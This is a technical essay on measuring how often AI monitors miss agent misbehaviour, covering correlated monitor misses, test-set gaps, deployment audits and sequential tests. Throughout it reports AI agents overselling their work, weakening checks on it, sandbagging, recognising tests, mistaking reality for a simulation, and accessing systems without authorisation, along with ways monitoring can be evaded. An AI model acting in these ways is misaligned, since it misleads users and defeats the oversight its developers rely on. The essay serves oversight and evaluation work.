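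Engineers who design safety equipment account for shared faults as *common-cause failures*. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines a common-cause factor as the probability that all the working channels of a redundant system fail once one of them does. For two channels that rarely fail, this factor nearly equals ρ. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and the factor is 0.05, shared causes make both channels fail about once in 200,000 demands, while independent failures coincide about once in 100 million. Making each channel more reliable widens this gap, because the rate of independent double failures falls with the square of the channel's failure rate, while the rate of shared failures falls only in proportion to it.

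*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a scoring method for control systems in nuclear power plants. The worst possible design receives a common-cause factor of 0.3 and the best about 0.001. Kohli's average correlation of 0.39 is higher than the worst design's factor. The comparison is loose, since the judges erred on a third of their items and plant equipment rarely fails. Still, treating two AI monitors as independent would mean assuming a factor of zero, which is lower than even the best design receives.

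The assumption of independence matters most when a developer wants to avoid testing. In the earlier example, three program versions each fail once in a million executions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the versions run once a second and fail independently, the chance that the majority vote fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

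Developers may be similarly tempted to assume that monitors miss cases independently. To meet the strictest target in the running example, two independent monitors would each need a miss rate of only one in 1,900, which a developer could show with about 5,700 positive cases instead of 11 million. But if their misses had a correlation of 0.39, the pair would miss about 740 times as many cases as the target allows, and even a correlation of 0.0005 would double their joint miss rate. Ruling out such a correlation by testing the pair directly would again require 11 million positive cases.

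### Layers that fail together

Many AI developers rely on several safeguards because they don't trust any single one. Engineers call this approach defence in depth, and it is standard in fields such as nuclear power. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate its appeal with an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently and any one of them is enough to prevent harm, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, they fail in 10% of cases, the same as a single safeguard.

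Under the beta-binomial model, ten safeguards with a correlation of 0.1 would all fail about once in 59,000 cases. This is about 170,000 times as often as if they were independent, but still about 6,000 times less often than a single safeguard would fail. At a correlation of 0.39, all ten would fail about once in 180 cases, so the nine extra safeguards would reduce the risk by a factor of only 18. Correlated safeguards are therefore usually worth having, but multiplying their failure rates understates the risk that they all fail.

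Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe, including debate between models and training on human feedback, with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical and left out monitoring to keep the scope narrow. They regard monitoring as a promising extra layer because it differs so much from the techniques they studied.

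They also recommend that researchers often favour a less reliable technique over a more reliable one if its failures are less correlated with those of existing techniques. The formula for joint misses supports this. If one AI monitor misses 5% of bad episodes, adding a second that also misses 5% reduces the misses to 2.1% when the correlation between the two monitors' misses is 0.39. Adding an independent check that misses 40% instead would reduce them to 2.0%.

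### Which differences help

Two monitors built separately will still have correlated misses if the same episodes are difficult for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the mathematics, which dates from work on software in the 1980s. Suppose bad episodes are half coding tasks and half email tasks, and each monitor misses 1% on code and 9% on email, or 5% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of task, both monitors miss 0.41% of bad episodes (the average of 1% × 1% and 9% × 9%), compared with 0.25% (5% × 5%) if their misses were independent overall. If one monitor instead misses 9% on code and 1% on email, both miss only 0.09% (1% × 9%) of each kind, so monitors with opposite weaknesses can do better than independent ones.

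Rewording a monitor's instructions is the easiest way to vary it, but it seems to achieve little. Kohli's judges were equivalent to between 2.15 and 2.18 independent votes under each of three prompts. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between them to 0.46. Nogueira and colleagues also found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on whether programs failed together.

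The evidence for using a different model is better. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by the same model in a majority vote, they obtained 24% of the improvement that independence would have given. With programs by different models, they obtained 44%. Zhang and Martinez found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated verdicts from one judge. Kohli found a lower correlation, 0.39, between different judges, though on different tasks.

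Choosing a model from a different company helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. But this measure tends to be high, because two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors.

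People differ from one another more than models do. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. A human reviewer who samples episodes directly may therefore catch things that another AI monitor would miss. Ghanem points out that this advantage shrinks if the reviewer reads the monitor's verdict before forming a view.

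Giving monitors different information could plausibly reduce shared misses, but there is little evidence that it does. One monitor might see only an agent's actions and another only its activations, so that a misleading explanation in the transcript could not fool both in the same way. Gorbett and colleagues mainly compared pairs of probes with pairs of text readers. Their results don't establish how well a probe and a text reader would work together, which is the combination a developer would probably want.

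Fixed rules and formal proofs differ most from a language model. Ghanem argues that they do not share a model's blind spots for the kinds of fault they cover, but does not present this as a measured result. The reasoning is strong for simple cases. A program that blocks all connections to unknown addresses will stop a data theft even if the transcript looks innocent to an AI monitor. But it will not stop an agent from sabotaging code inside its own container, so it adds no protection if the AI monitor misses the sabotage.

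## When test cases differ from real misbehaviour

A monitor's measured miss rate depends on which bad episodes a developer tests it on, and so does the measured correlation between two monitors. If those episodes are easier to catch than the ones that occur in practice, the measured miss rate will be too low, no matter how many episodes the test includes.

### Why developers construct most positive cases

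Real cases of serious misbehaviour are too rare to fill a test set. Anthropic found four incidents of unauthorised access in 481 million transcripts, and a monitor that caught all four could still miss up to 53% of such incidents.

A test set made from known cases will probably contain too few of the kind that people and monitors overlook, because known cases are the ones somebody noticed. One of the four incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

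Developers therefore construct most of the examples of misbehaviour they use to test monitors. They write transcripts by hand, instruct a model to misbehave, or train one to do so. METR (2025) released MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that contains both natural and prompted misbehaviour. It warned that the natural examples are few and lack variety, and that the prompted ones are often obvious, while agents may be capable of subtler strategies. Some sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, probably can't be detected from a transcript. METR considers a strong score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks.

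### An obvious kind and a subtle kind

Suppose that bad episodes come in two kinds, with these invented numbers:

| Kind | Share of bad episodes | Miss rate | Contribution to overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Subtle | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Both | 100% | | 1.0% |

Subtle cases account for nine tenths of the misses. A developer who tests the monitor only on obvious cases will measure a miss rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. With 100 bad episodes a day, as in the running example, the developer would expect a miss every ten days but get one every day.

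Testing more obvious cases does not help. With 100,000 of them, the developer would see about 100 misses and could say with 95% confidence that the miss rate was between 0.08% and 0.12%, but the true rate is far outside that narrow interval. A random sample of 300 cases from real bad episodes would include about three subtle ones, and the monitor would have only a 5% chance of catching all 300.

A developer guided by the obvious cases would also work on reducing the wrong misses. Eliminating every miss among those cases would produce a perfect test score but lower the true miss rate only from 1.0% to 0.9%. Halving the miss rate on subtle cases would lower the true rate to 0.55% but leave the test score unchanged.

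The developer could model a new test set on real episodes that the monitor has already flagged, but only about 0.1% of those would be subtle, because the monitor catches so few of that kind. A test set with the same proportions would give a miss rate of 0.19%, still about a fifth of the true rate.

Adding many subtle cases lets the developer measure both miss rates, but the developer can't estimate the overall miss rate well without also knowing how common each kind is in practice. If the subtle kind made up 0.1% of real bad episodes, the overall miss rate would be 0.19%. If it made up 10%, the overall rate would be 9.1%.

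### What links a test to a deployment

A result on one distribution of cases puts no limit on the result for another unless some assumption links the two. Kaur shows this with an extreme example in which all the harm comes from a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of the real traffic. The test would nearly always show no harm, even though the true rate of harm could be close to 100%.

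One possible linking assumption is that the test set represents all real bad episodes except a share *w*. The monitor might miss every episode in that share, so the overall miss rate could be as high as *w* even if the monitor caught every test case. To meet the strictest target in the running example, the developer would have to believe that the test cases represent all but one in 3.6 million real bad episodes.

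A weaker assumption is that no kind of bad episode is more than *c* times as common in practice as in the test. The true miss rate is then at most *c* times the measured one. If subtle cases made up 0.1% of the test and 1% of real bad episodes, *c* would be 10. The measured rate of 0.19% would then give a limit of 1.9%, which is above the true rate of 1.0%. If the test had no subtle cases, no finite *c* would be large enough, so the test would give no limit. Developers can keep *c* small by deliberately including many subtle cases, but only for kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

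Kaur measured how much two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real user queries. Prompts in the benchmarks were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries, depending on how she represented the text. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so using both is not the same as sampling real use.

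However, the real queries came from ordinary use, and people who write harmful prompts for a benchmark are trying to imitate attackers, so the benchmarks could be close to real attacks and still look nothing like ordinary queries. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and she considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. Similarity of wording also does not measure how often a model answers harmfully, let alone how often a monitor misses a bad agent transcript.

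Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a gap of this kind. The company had deliberately trained a model to misbehave under conditions it considered plausible in real use, and its alignment audit did not detect the problem. The misbehaviour did not appear in current internal use either, although a new tool could have brought it out. Anthropic took the result as consistent with its view that the audit may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in the situations it samples. The company's monitoring did detect the misbehaviour, which is a good reason to have a monitor as well as an audit.

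OpenAI had a similar experience with the long-running model that it withdrew from internal use. Many of its controls judged one action at a time, but some of the model's misbehaviour consisted of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in production. This is some evidence that tests based on real incidents carry over to deployment better than invented ones, though OpenAI gave no figures. Such tests cover only failures that have already happened. Elsewhere, OpenAI has written that "unknown unknowns" appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

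### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic test can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 10% of the tests provide evidence about its behaviour in deployment, so the upper bound on the bad-episode rate *b* is ten times higher. If the model recognises every test, clean results provide no bound on *b*, however many there are.

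Kaur generalises this argument. If a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is in a test, all its test results reflect that policy, and more tests cannot reveal anything beyond it. She adds that developers can overestimate a red-team procedure in the same way. They may measure how often it exposes a reference model known to be unsafe, but the model they want to assess may behave better because it recognises the test.

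It is unclear how often current models do this. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its assessment that models' awareness of being evaluated may be more common than it believes.

Models can also mistake reality for a test. In the four incidents at Anthropic, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when it was actually online. According to the letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the model Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. If a model misbehaves more when it thinks its environment is simulated, a test may overstate how often it misbehaves in ordinary work. But the model could also do real harm if it mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

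The measured miss rate *m* may be too low if a model told to misbehave discusses its plan more openly than one that misbehaves on its own. Anthropic checked this on SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an agent pursues a hidden goal alongside its assigned one. The monitor flagged 96% of conversations chosen for stealthiness, and 97% when Anthropic removed direct discussion of the hidden goal from the agent's reasoning. So, at least on these tasks, the monitor does not seem to rely on the agent openly discussing its hidden goal.

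### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI has not published a miss rate for real traffic. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), tens of millions of internal coding episodes produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, but no real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure false negatives on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

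If "tens of millions" means 30 million independent episodes, the rule of three puts the rate of highest-severity alerts below one in 10 million. But an episode triggers such an alert only if it is bad and the monitor catches it, so this is a limit on *b* × (1 − *m*). If the monitor missed 90% of the worst episodes, *b* could be as high as one in a million.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging, but in the example with two kinds of bad episode, employees who noticed only the obvious kind would find that the monitor caught 99.9% of what they reported. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, though OpenAI noted that the test is easier than real deployment in several respects.

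OpenAI tested a new monitoring system for its long-running model by replaying a small set of real situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It did not publish the number of cases, and a replay does not always make the model misbehave again.

Anthropic has published more numbers. Its April 2026 update gives results for two monitors that review internal use of its models. The last column here is calculated from the counts and treats the cases as independent:

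| Test cases | Flagged | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with models trained to misbehave | 3 of 3 | 63% |
| Transcripts from an internal red-team exercise | 5 of 5 | 45% |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless or risky behaviour | 5 of 7 | 66% |
| Runs in which an agent completed a hidden side task | 93% of 69 | 15% |
| A hard benchmark of 20 transcripts, each judged three times | 87% | 23% to 34% |

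The last bound is a range because three verdicts on the same transcript are worth somewhere between one and three independent ones.

The least demanding target in the running example, a miss rate of 2.3%, requires about 130 cases, and none of these sets has that many. The strictest target requires about 160,000 times as many cases as the set of 69. Anthropic gives percentages for several other sets without the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a bound for them.

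Larger sets would not have helped, because the measured miss rates of 7% and 13% are already above 2.3%. However, Anthropic's monitors review a much smaller fleet than the one in the example. Some of the cases are also deliberately hard, so these rates may overstate how much the monitors miss in practice.

Test cases could also understate the miss rate. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found at least one strategy that it almost never caught. The miss rate can therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the test cases. Anthropic nevertheless thinks that the monitor catches most kinds of misaligned behaviour, mainly because it doubts that Mythos Preview would discover and competently use the weaknesses without being told about them. This linking assumption may well be right, but the test scores don't support it, because it concerns which attacks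 the model would choose.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitor more chances to catch it. Its example is a model that decides independently at each of many opportunities whether to attack, at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. Even at that rate, the chance of either no attack or at least two is about 63%. But more than half of that 63% is the chance of no attack, and if such a model attacks at all, it attacks exactly once 58% of the time. Repeated attacks are more likely than a single one only if the expected number of attacks is above about 1.3, and Anthropic has no measurement of that number.

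### What outsiders can check

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders cannot assess how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's monitoring works overall. OpenAI compares its monitoring with employee reports, but the comparison means little if employees catch only blatant misbehaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag constructed attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about this kind of monitoring.

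Anthropic's April update includes one small test of those later filters. The company planted the five red-team transcripts in a day of real traffic, and the second stage passed on four. One miss in five is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 66%. That rate matters a great deal because the second stage discards 95% of what the first stage flags. Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many bad cases the new versions discard.

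GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. Report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.
2. Report what share of constructed attacks reaches human review.
3. Report what share of those attacks the reviewers escalate.
4. Report how long detection takes.
5. Make constructed attacks similar to the attacks a misaligned model might really attempt.

The first four items would let outsiders estimate the coverage gap *u*, the miss rate of the whole pipeline and the response delay. The fifth is the linking assumption, and GovAI notes that the second and third figures are informative only if this assumption holds. The list should also include the number of attacks behind each percentage. Catching four out of five attacks and catching 8,000 out of 10,000 are both 80%, but the true miss rate could be as high as 66% in the first case and about 21% in the second.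 Companies often leave such numbers out. Kaur looked at nine safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials.

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. "Most" is still too imprecise for an outsider to use in a formula.

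In October 2026, three researchers at METR, an outside evaluator, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

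The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the researchers did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. If they are right about the withheld examples, outsiders who rely on published test scores will tend to overrate the monitoring.

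### How often agents misbehave in real sessions

Researchers can avoid both constructed cases and test recognition by studying real use, though the evidence from real use is better for *b* than for *m*. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviours. One was overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The other was monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production.

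| Source of sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own coding agents | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Both behaviours were more than ten times as frequent in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions, so a developer who applied one user group's *b* to another could be badly wrong. Even within SWE-chat, one user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for an agent to break. Many other sessions had no checks to evade.

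A language model judged the transcripts, and a second model challenged every case the first had called severe. This procedure removes false alarms but can't recover cases the first judge overlooked. Transluce also found it hard to catch agents that misled by omission, and it labelled a case severe only if the transcript alone proved it. The true rates may therefore be higher.

At 1.9%, *b* would be 19,000 times the one in a million assumed in the running example. With a fleet running 100 million episodes a day, a monitor would have to miss fewer than one bad episode in 2.7 million to give even a 50% chance of a day with no undetected case. Most of these cases are much less serious than a break-in, so an operator could probably tolerate many misses. Transluce's own sessions are also too few to show that *b* is below one in a million, which would take 3 million sessions without a case. A share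 that rounds to 0.0% of 3,671 sessions means at most one case, and if there were none, the upper bound on *b* would be 0.08%.

SWE-chat could also supply real positive cases, which developers lack. The percentages imply about 95 severe cases of monitor evasion and 86 of overselling, though some sessions may contain both. If a monitor caught all of them and they were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate for these behaviours would be about 1.7%, which would meet the 2.3% target. But the set includes only cases that a language-model judge recognised, so a monitor built on a similar model would probably do better on them than on the cases the judge missed.

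## Evidence gathered during deployment

Once a model is in use, the developer can study real episodes instead of assuming that test cases resemble them. Deployment also produces far more episodes than any test. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) estimated how often five OpenAI models failed in various ways, using at least about 200,000 production conversations per model. They also had the same models answer about 100,000 older public chats to test how well an outsider could have predicted those rates. For three of the models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting whether work was complete, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Evidence from deployment is therefore hardest to replace for agents, which can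 also do the most damage.

Even a sample of 200,000 conversations is small compared with the number a fleet handles. A failure has to occur in about one conversation in 67,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing in the sample.

### What a clean record predicts

Suppose a fleet has completed *n* episodes without a failure, and an assessor wants to know how likely the next *k* are to be clean too. Assume that episodes are independent and share one unknown failure rate *p*, and that the assessor starts with a uniform prior (every value of *p* equally likely). For a given *p*, the chance of *n* clean episodes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of *n* + *k* clean episodes is likewise 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next *k* are clean, given that the first *n* were:

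(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1)

For large *n*, this gives:

| Further episodes | Chance that all are clean | Expected failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| *n*/99 | 99% | 0.01 |
| *n* | 50% | 1 |
| 9*n* | 10% | 9 |
| 99*n* | 1% | 99 |

The second row is the counterpart for episodes of the even odds that Littlewood and Strigini derived for hours of operation.

An assessor with good reasons to trust the system can start with a more favourable prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's version, this prior can work like extra hours of failure-free operation added to the record. But an assessor who will test for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, must believe nearly that much before testing starts.

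A very long period of operation can establish that a system has a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini mention the US Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They add that this was before a large outage on 15 January 1990.

### Releasing in stages

Developers often release a model to a small group before larger ones. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. Each stage can be larger than all earlier stages combined. The example fleet completes more episodes in a day than OpenAI's monitor reviewed in five months of internal coding.

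Suppose a developer has seen no failures in 1 million episodes and wants to reach a total of 100 million. It could multiply the total by ten twice, or double it about seven times. It could also keep each stage small enough to have a 99% chance of no failures, which would take about 460 stages, each adding about 1% to the total. Under the uniform prior, the chance of reaching 100 million without a failure is 1% in all three cases, so smaller stages do not make a first failure less likely.

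Small stages limit how many failures accumulate before the developer reacts. If the developer reviews the record only between stages, it should expect about one failure in a stage that doubles the total number of episodes and nine in a stage that multiplies it by ten. A developer that reacts as soon as it learns of a failure also benefits from small stages, because fewer episodes run while it is responding.

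All of this assumes that somebody notices the failures. If people notice only one failure in ten, *n* episodes with no known failure count as only *n*/10 clean ones, and the chance that the next *n* contain no failure falls from 50% to 9%. The worst case is failures the monitor missed, because only users, outside victims or a separate check can reveal them. If nobody would ever notice a certain kind of failure, a clean record provides no evidence about it.

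Failures also take time to notice. If it takes three days to notice a failure and the fleet doubles every day, the fleet will be eight times larger by the time anyone knows about the first one. Each stage of deployment should therefore last longer than it usually takes to notice a failure.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, warned that nobody can infer a program's reliability in one environment from its failures in another. A company's engineers give an agent different tasks than the public will, and attackers may not bother with a product that has few users. Choosing early users at random from the eventual population would solve part of this problem, but would not bring in attackers who are waiting for a larger target.

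When a stage reveals a failure, the developer will try to fix it and must then decide how much of the earlier record still counts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure that the fix caused. A cautious assessor would start a new record after every significant change to the model or the monitor.

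### Auditing episodes that the monitor passed

Auditors can measure misses directly by reading a random sample of unflagged episodes. OpenAI says it checks its monitors using audits of current internal traffic, recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming. A random audit needs no constructed cases, and it samples each kind of missed episode in proportion to how often it occurs, including kinds that nobody thought to test.

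By the rule of three, a developer would have to audit 3 million unflagged episodes and find no bad ones to show that fewer than one in a million is bad. At ten minutes each, that is about 250 years of full-time work for one person. In the running example, this audit would also prove nothing about the monitor, because only one episode in a million is bad to begin with, so even a monitor that missed every bad episode would meet the limit. To show that the monitor misses no more than 5% of bad episodes, the developer would have to audit 60 million.

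AI auditors can do most of the reading, but they make errors of their own. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A language model labels a sample of the content, which cut the cost more than tenfold compared with human review. If the labeller recognises a share *r* of real violations and wrongly labels a share *f* of harmless items, the measured rate is

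*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the true rate. When violations are rare, false alarms dominate the result, as they do for monitors. In the running example, where *p* is 5 × 10^−8, a labeller with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would measure a rate 20,000 times too high.

Dobi and colleagues can correct for this by subtracting the known false alarm rate, *f*. That works when violations are fairly common, but the developer in the running example would have to know *f* to within a few parts in 100 million. It would be easier to have people check everything the AI auditor reports. In an audit of 3 million episodes, they would have about 3,000 false alarms to check, which would take 500 hours, compared with 500,000 hours to check every episode.

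The AI auditor also misses some bad episodes. If it recognises only a share *r* of those the monitor missed, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*r* × *n*). This share may be much lower than the auditor's recall on bad episodes in general, because the monitor has already caught the easy ones. An auditor built on the same model as the monitor may recognise hardly any of the episodes the monitor missed.

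An auditor can use more computing power on each episode than the monitor can, and it can wait for later evidence. A week later, the user may have complained, or the database may show that a promised refund never went through. A developer can estimate *r* by hiding known monitor misses among the episodes the auditor reads, but the estimate covers only the kinds of miss already discovered.

### Auditing suspicious episodes more often

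An auditor with a limited budget can read more of the episodes that look suspicious and correct for this afterwards, as in importance sampling. Each bad episode found counts as 1 divided by the chance that the audit would select it. Suppose that a million unflagged episodes include 100 bad ones, most of them just below the monitor's threshold, and that the auditor can read 10,000. The numbers are invented:

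| | Just below the threshold | All other unflagged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Bad episodes | 80 | 20 |
| Episodes audited | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Bad episodes found, on average | 40 | 0.1 |
| Weight of each | 2 | 198 |

The estimate averages 40 × 2 + 0.1 × 198, or about 100, which is correct. A simple random audit of 10,000 episodes would find one bad episode on average and none 37% of the time. Weighting reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from about 100 to about 64 and gives the developer forty times as many misses to study.

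Weighting an audit toward suspicious episodes helps find misses near the threshold, but it weakens the upper bound on total misses. In nine audits out of ten, the auditor finds nothing among the 5,000 less suspicious episodes. By the rule of three, the 990,000 episodes they represent could still include almost 600 bad ones. A simple random audit that found nothing would limit the total to 300. The bound on harmless-looking misses depends on how many harmless-looking episodes the auditor reads.

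The correction works only if every episode has some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues make an item's chance proportional to its number of views multiplied by (*s* + ε), where *s* is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The small constant ε keeps items with very low scores eligible for selection. The score affects only which items the labeller sees and is not used as a label.

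A signal from another source could help find the misses a monitor is confident about, which its own score can't identify. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models, and the judges found some problems that the users themselves did not appear to notice. The signal is more useful for discovering kinds of failure nobody was looking for than for measuring a rare failure more precisely. With only a twofold difference, even the best sampling weights would reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 3%, however common such conversations are.

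OpenAI also has a method, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), that combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to select the most valuable data for safety evaluation. To estimate a failure rate from data selected by any such method, a developer has to know each conversation's chance of being selected.

### Checking the record every day

Operators check their records constantly, and ordinary confidence bounds do not account for repeated checks. The error rate of an *anytime-valid* test stays below the stated limit no matter how often the records are checked.

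One such test works like a series of bets. Let *q* be the failure rate that the developer wants to rule out, and *p_0* a lower rate that it hopes the system achieves. The developer starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each episode that the system is as good as *p_0*. After *n* episodes with *k* failures, it has

((1 − *p_0*) / (1 − *q*))^(*n* − *k*) × (*p_0* / *q*)^*k*

dollars. If the true failure rate is *q* or higher at every episode, each bet is fair or unfavourable. The chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even if the developer plays forever. A developer that approves the system when it reaches 20 dollars will therefore wrongly approve such a system at most 5% of the time.

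Suppose *q* is one in a million and *p_0* is half of that. Each clean episode increases the money very slightly, and each failure halves it. With no failures, the developer reaches 20 dollars after 6 million episodes, twice as many as the rule of three requires. In return, a failure adds only about 1.4 million clean episodes to the requirement instead of ending the test. If the developer sets *p_0* to zero, the requirement falls to 3 million, but a single failure loses all the money.

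The bets don't have to be independent. But the test rules out only systems whose failure rate is at least *q* at every step, given everything that has happened so far, so it can approve a system whose failure rate is low now and high later.

### Approvals that the developer can withdraw

A one-time certificate applies to the system as tested, but models, tasks and attacks change. A model might also behave differently once it infers that it has passed. As Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, no one-time test can bound a system's later behaviour if the system can change after passing.

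A revocable approval lasts only while the evidence stays good. The developer keeps observing the system and reverses the bets, so that failures increase the money and clean episodes reduce it. When the money reaches the limit, the developer withdraws approval. The developer can then support the claim that either the failure rate will stay low or it will soon stop the system, without having to predict every change.

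How soon this happens depends on the design of the test. Suppose the example fleet is allowed 5 known failures a day, and the developer bets that the rate has risen to 50. If the rate is 50 from the first day, the developer reaches 20 dollars in about an hour. But if the fleet has 30 normal days before the rate rises to 50, the developer loses so much money on those days that winning it back takes about two weeks and some 700 failures. A long good record would therefore delay the withdrawal.

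The developer can solve this by starting a new test each day. To keep the chance of a wrongful withdrawal below 5% over a year, it can divide the 5% among 365 tests, which raises the limit for each from $20 to $7,300. A test that starts when the rate rises then takes about three hours, or six failures, to reach its limit. The developer also needs time to stop the system, and it has to learn of failures quickly, because a test that runs for a day can't use a missed episode discovered a month later.

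Some developers have begun to describe approval as a condition for continuing a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI considers full safety cases (comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk) a goal to work towards, and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

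### Harms that nobody can undo

The main objection to relying on evidence from deployment is that it often means learning from failures, which is too late if a single failure does permanent damage. Deploying in small stages and keeping approval revocable don't make the first failure less likely, so the developer can rely only on the absence of failures so far.

The usual reply is that disasters have precursors, which are much more frequent. Aviation authorities, for example, learn from near-collisions as well as crashes. Littlewood notes that confidential reporting of near-collisions has worked well, and suggests the same for failures of safety-critical software, because companies are reluctant to share data that could make their products look bad. He suggests mandatory reporting as an alternative.

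For an AI fleet, a precursor might be an agent that escapes from its container but does no damage. Suppose this happens ten times a day for 300 days, and none of the 3,000 escapes leads to permanent harm. By the rule of three, fewer than one escape in 1,000 leads to such harm, which at ten escapes a day means less than once every 100 days. But 300 days without permanent harm gives the same limit, so counting near misses that end well does not by itself strengthen the evidence.

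By counting escapes, the developer can see within days whether they have become more frequent or whether a fix has reduced them from ten a day to one. It could wait years to see a change in the rate of permanent harm. But the developer can conclude that a tenfold drop in escapes makes permanent harm ten times rarer only by assuming that the harm always begins with an escape and that the remaining escapes are no more dangerous than the ones it prevented. The second assumption fails if the fix stops clumsy escapes and leaves the skilful ones.

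Someone also has to notice the near misses, and most of those on record will be episodes the monitor caught, so they provide little evidence about the kinds of episode it misses. Littlewood makes a similar point about computer security, where data are scarce partly because breaches are by nature incompletely observed.

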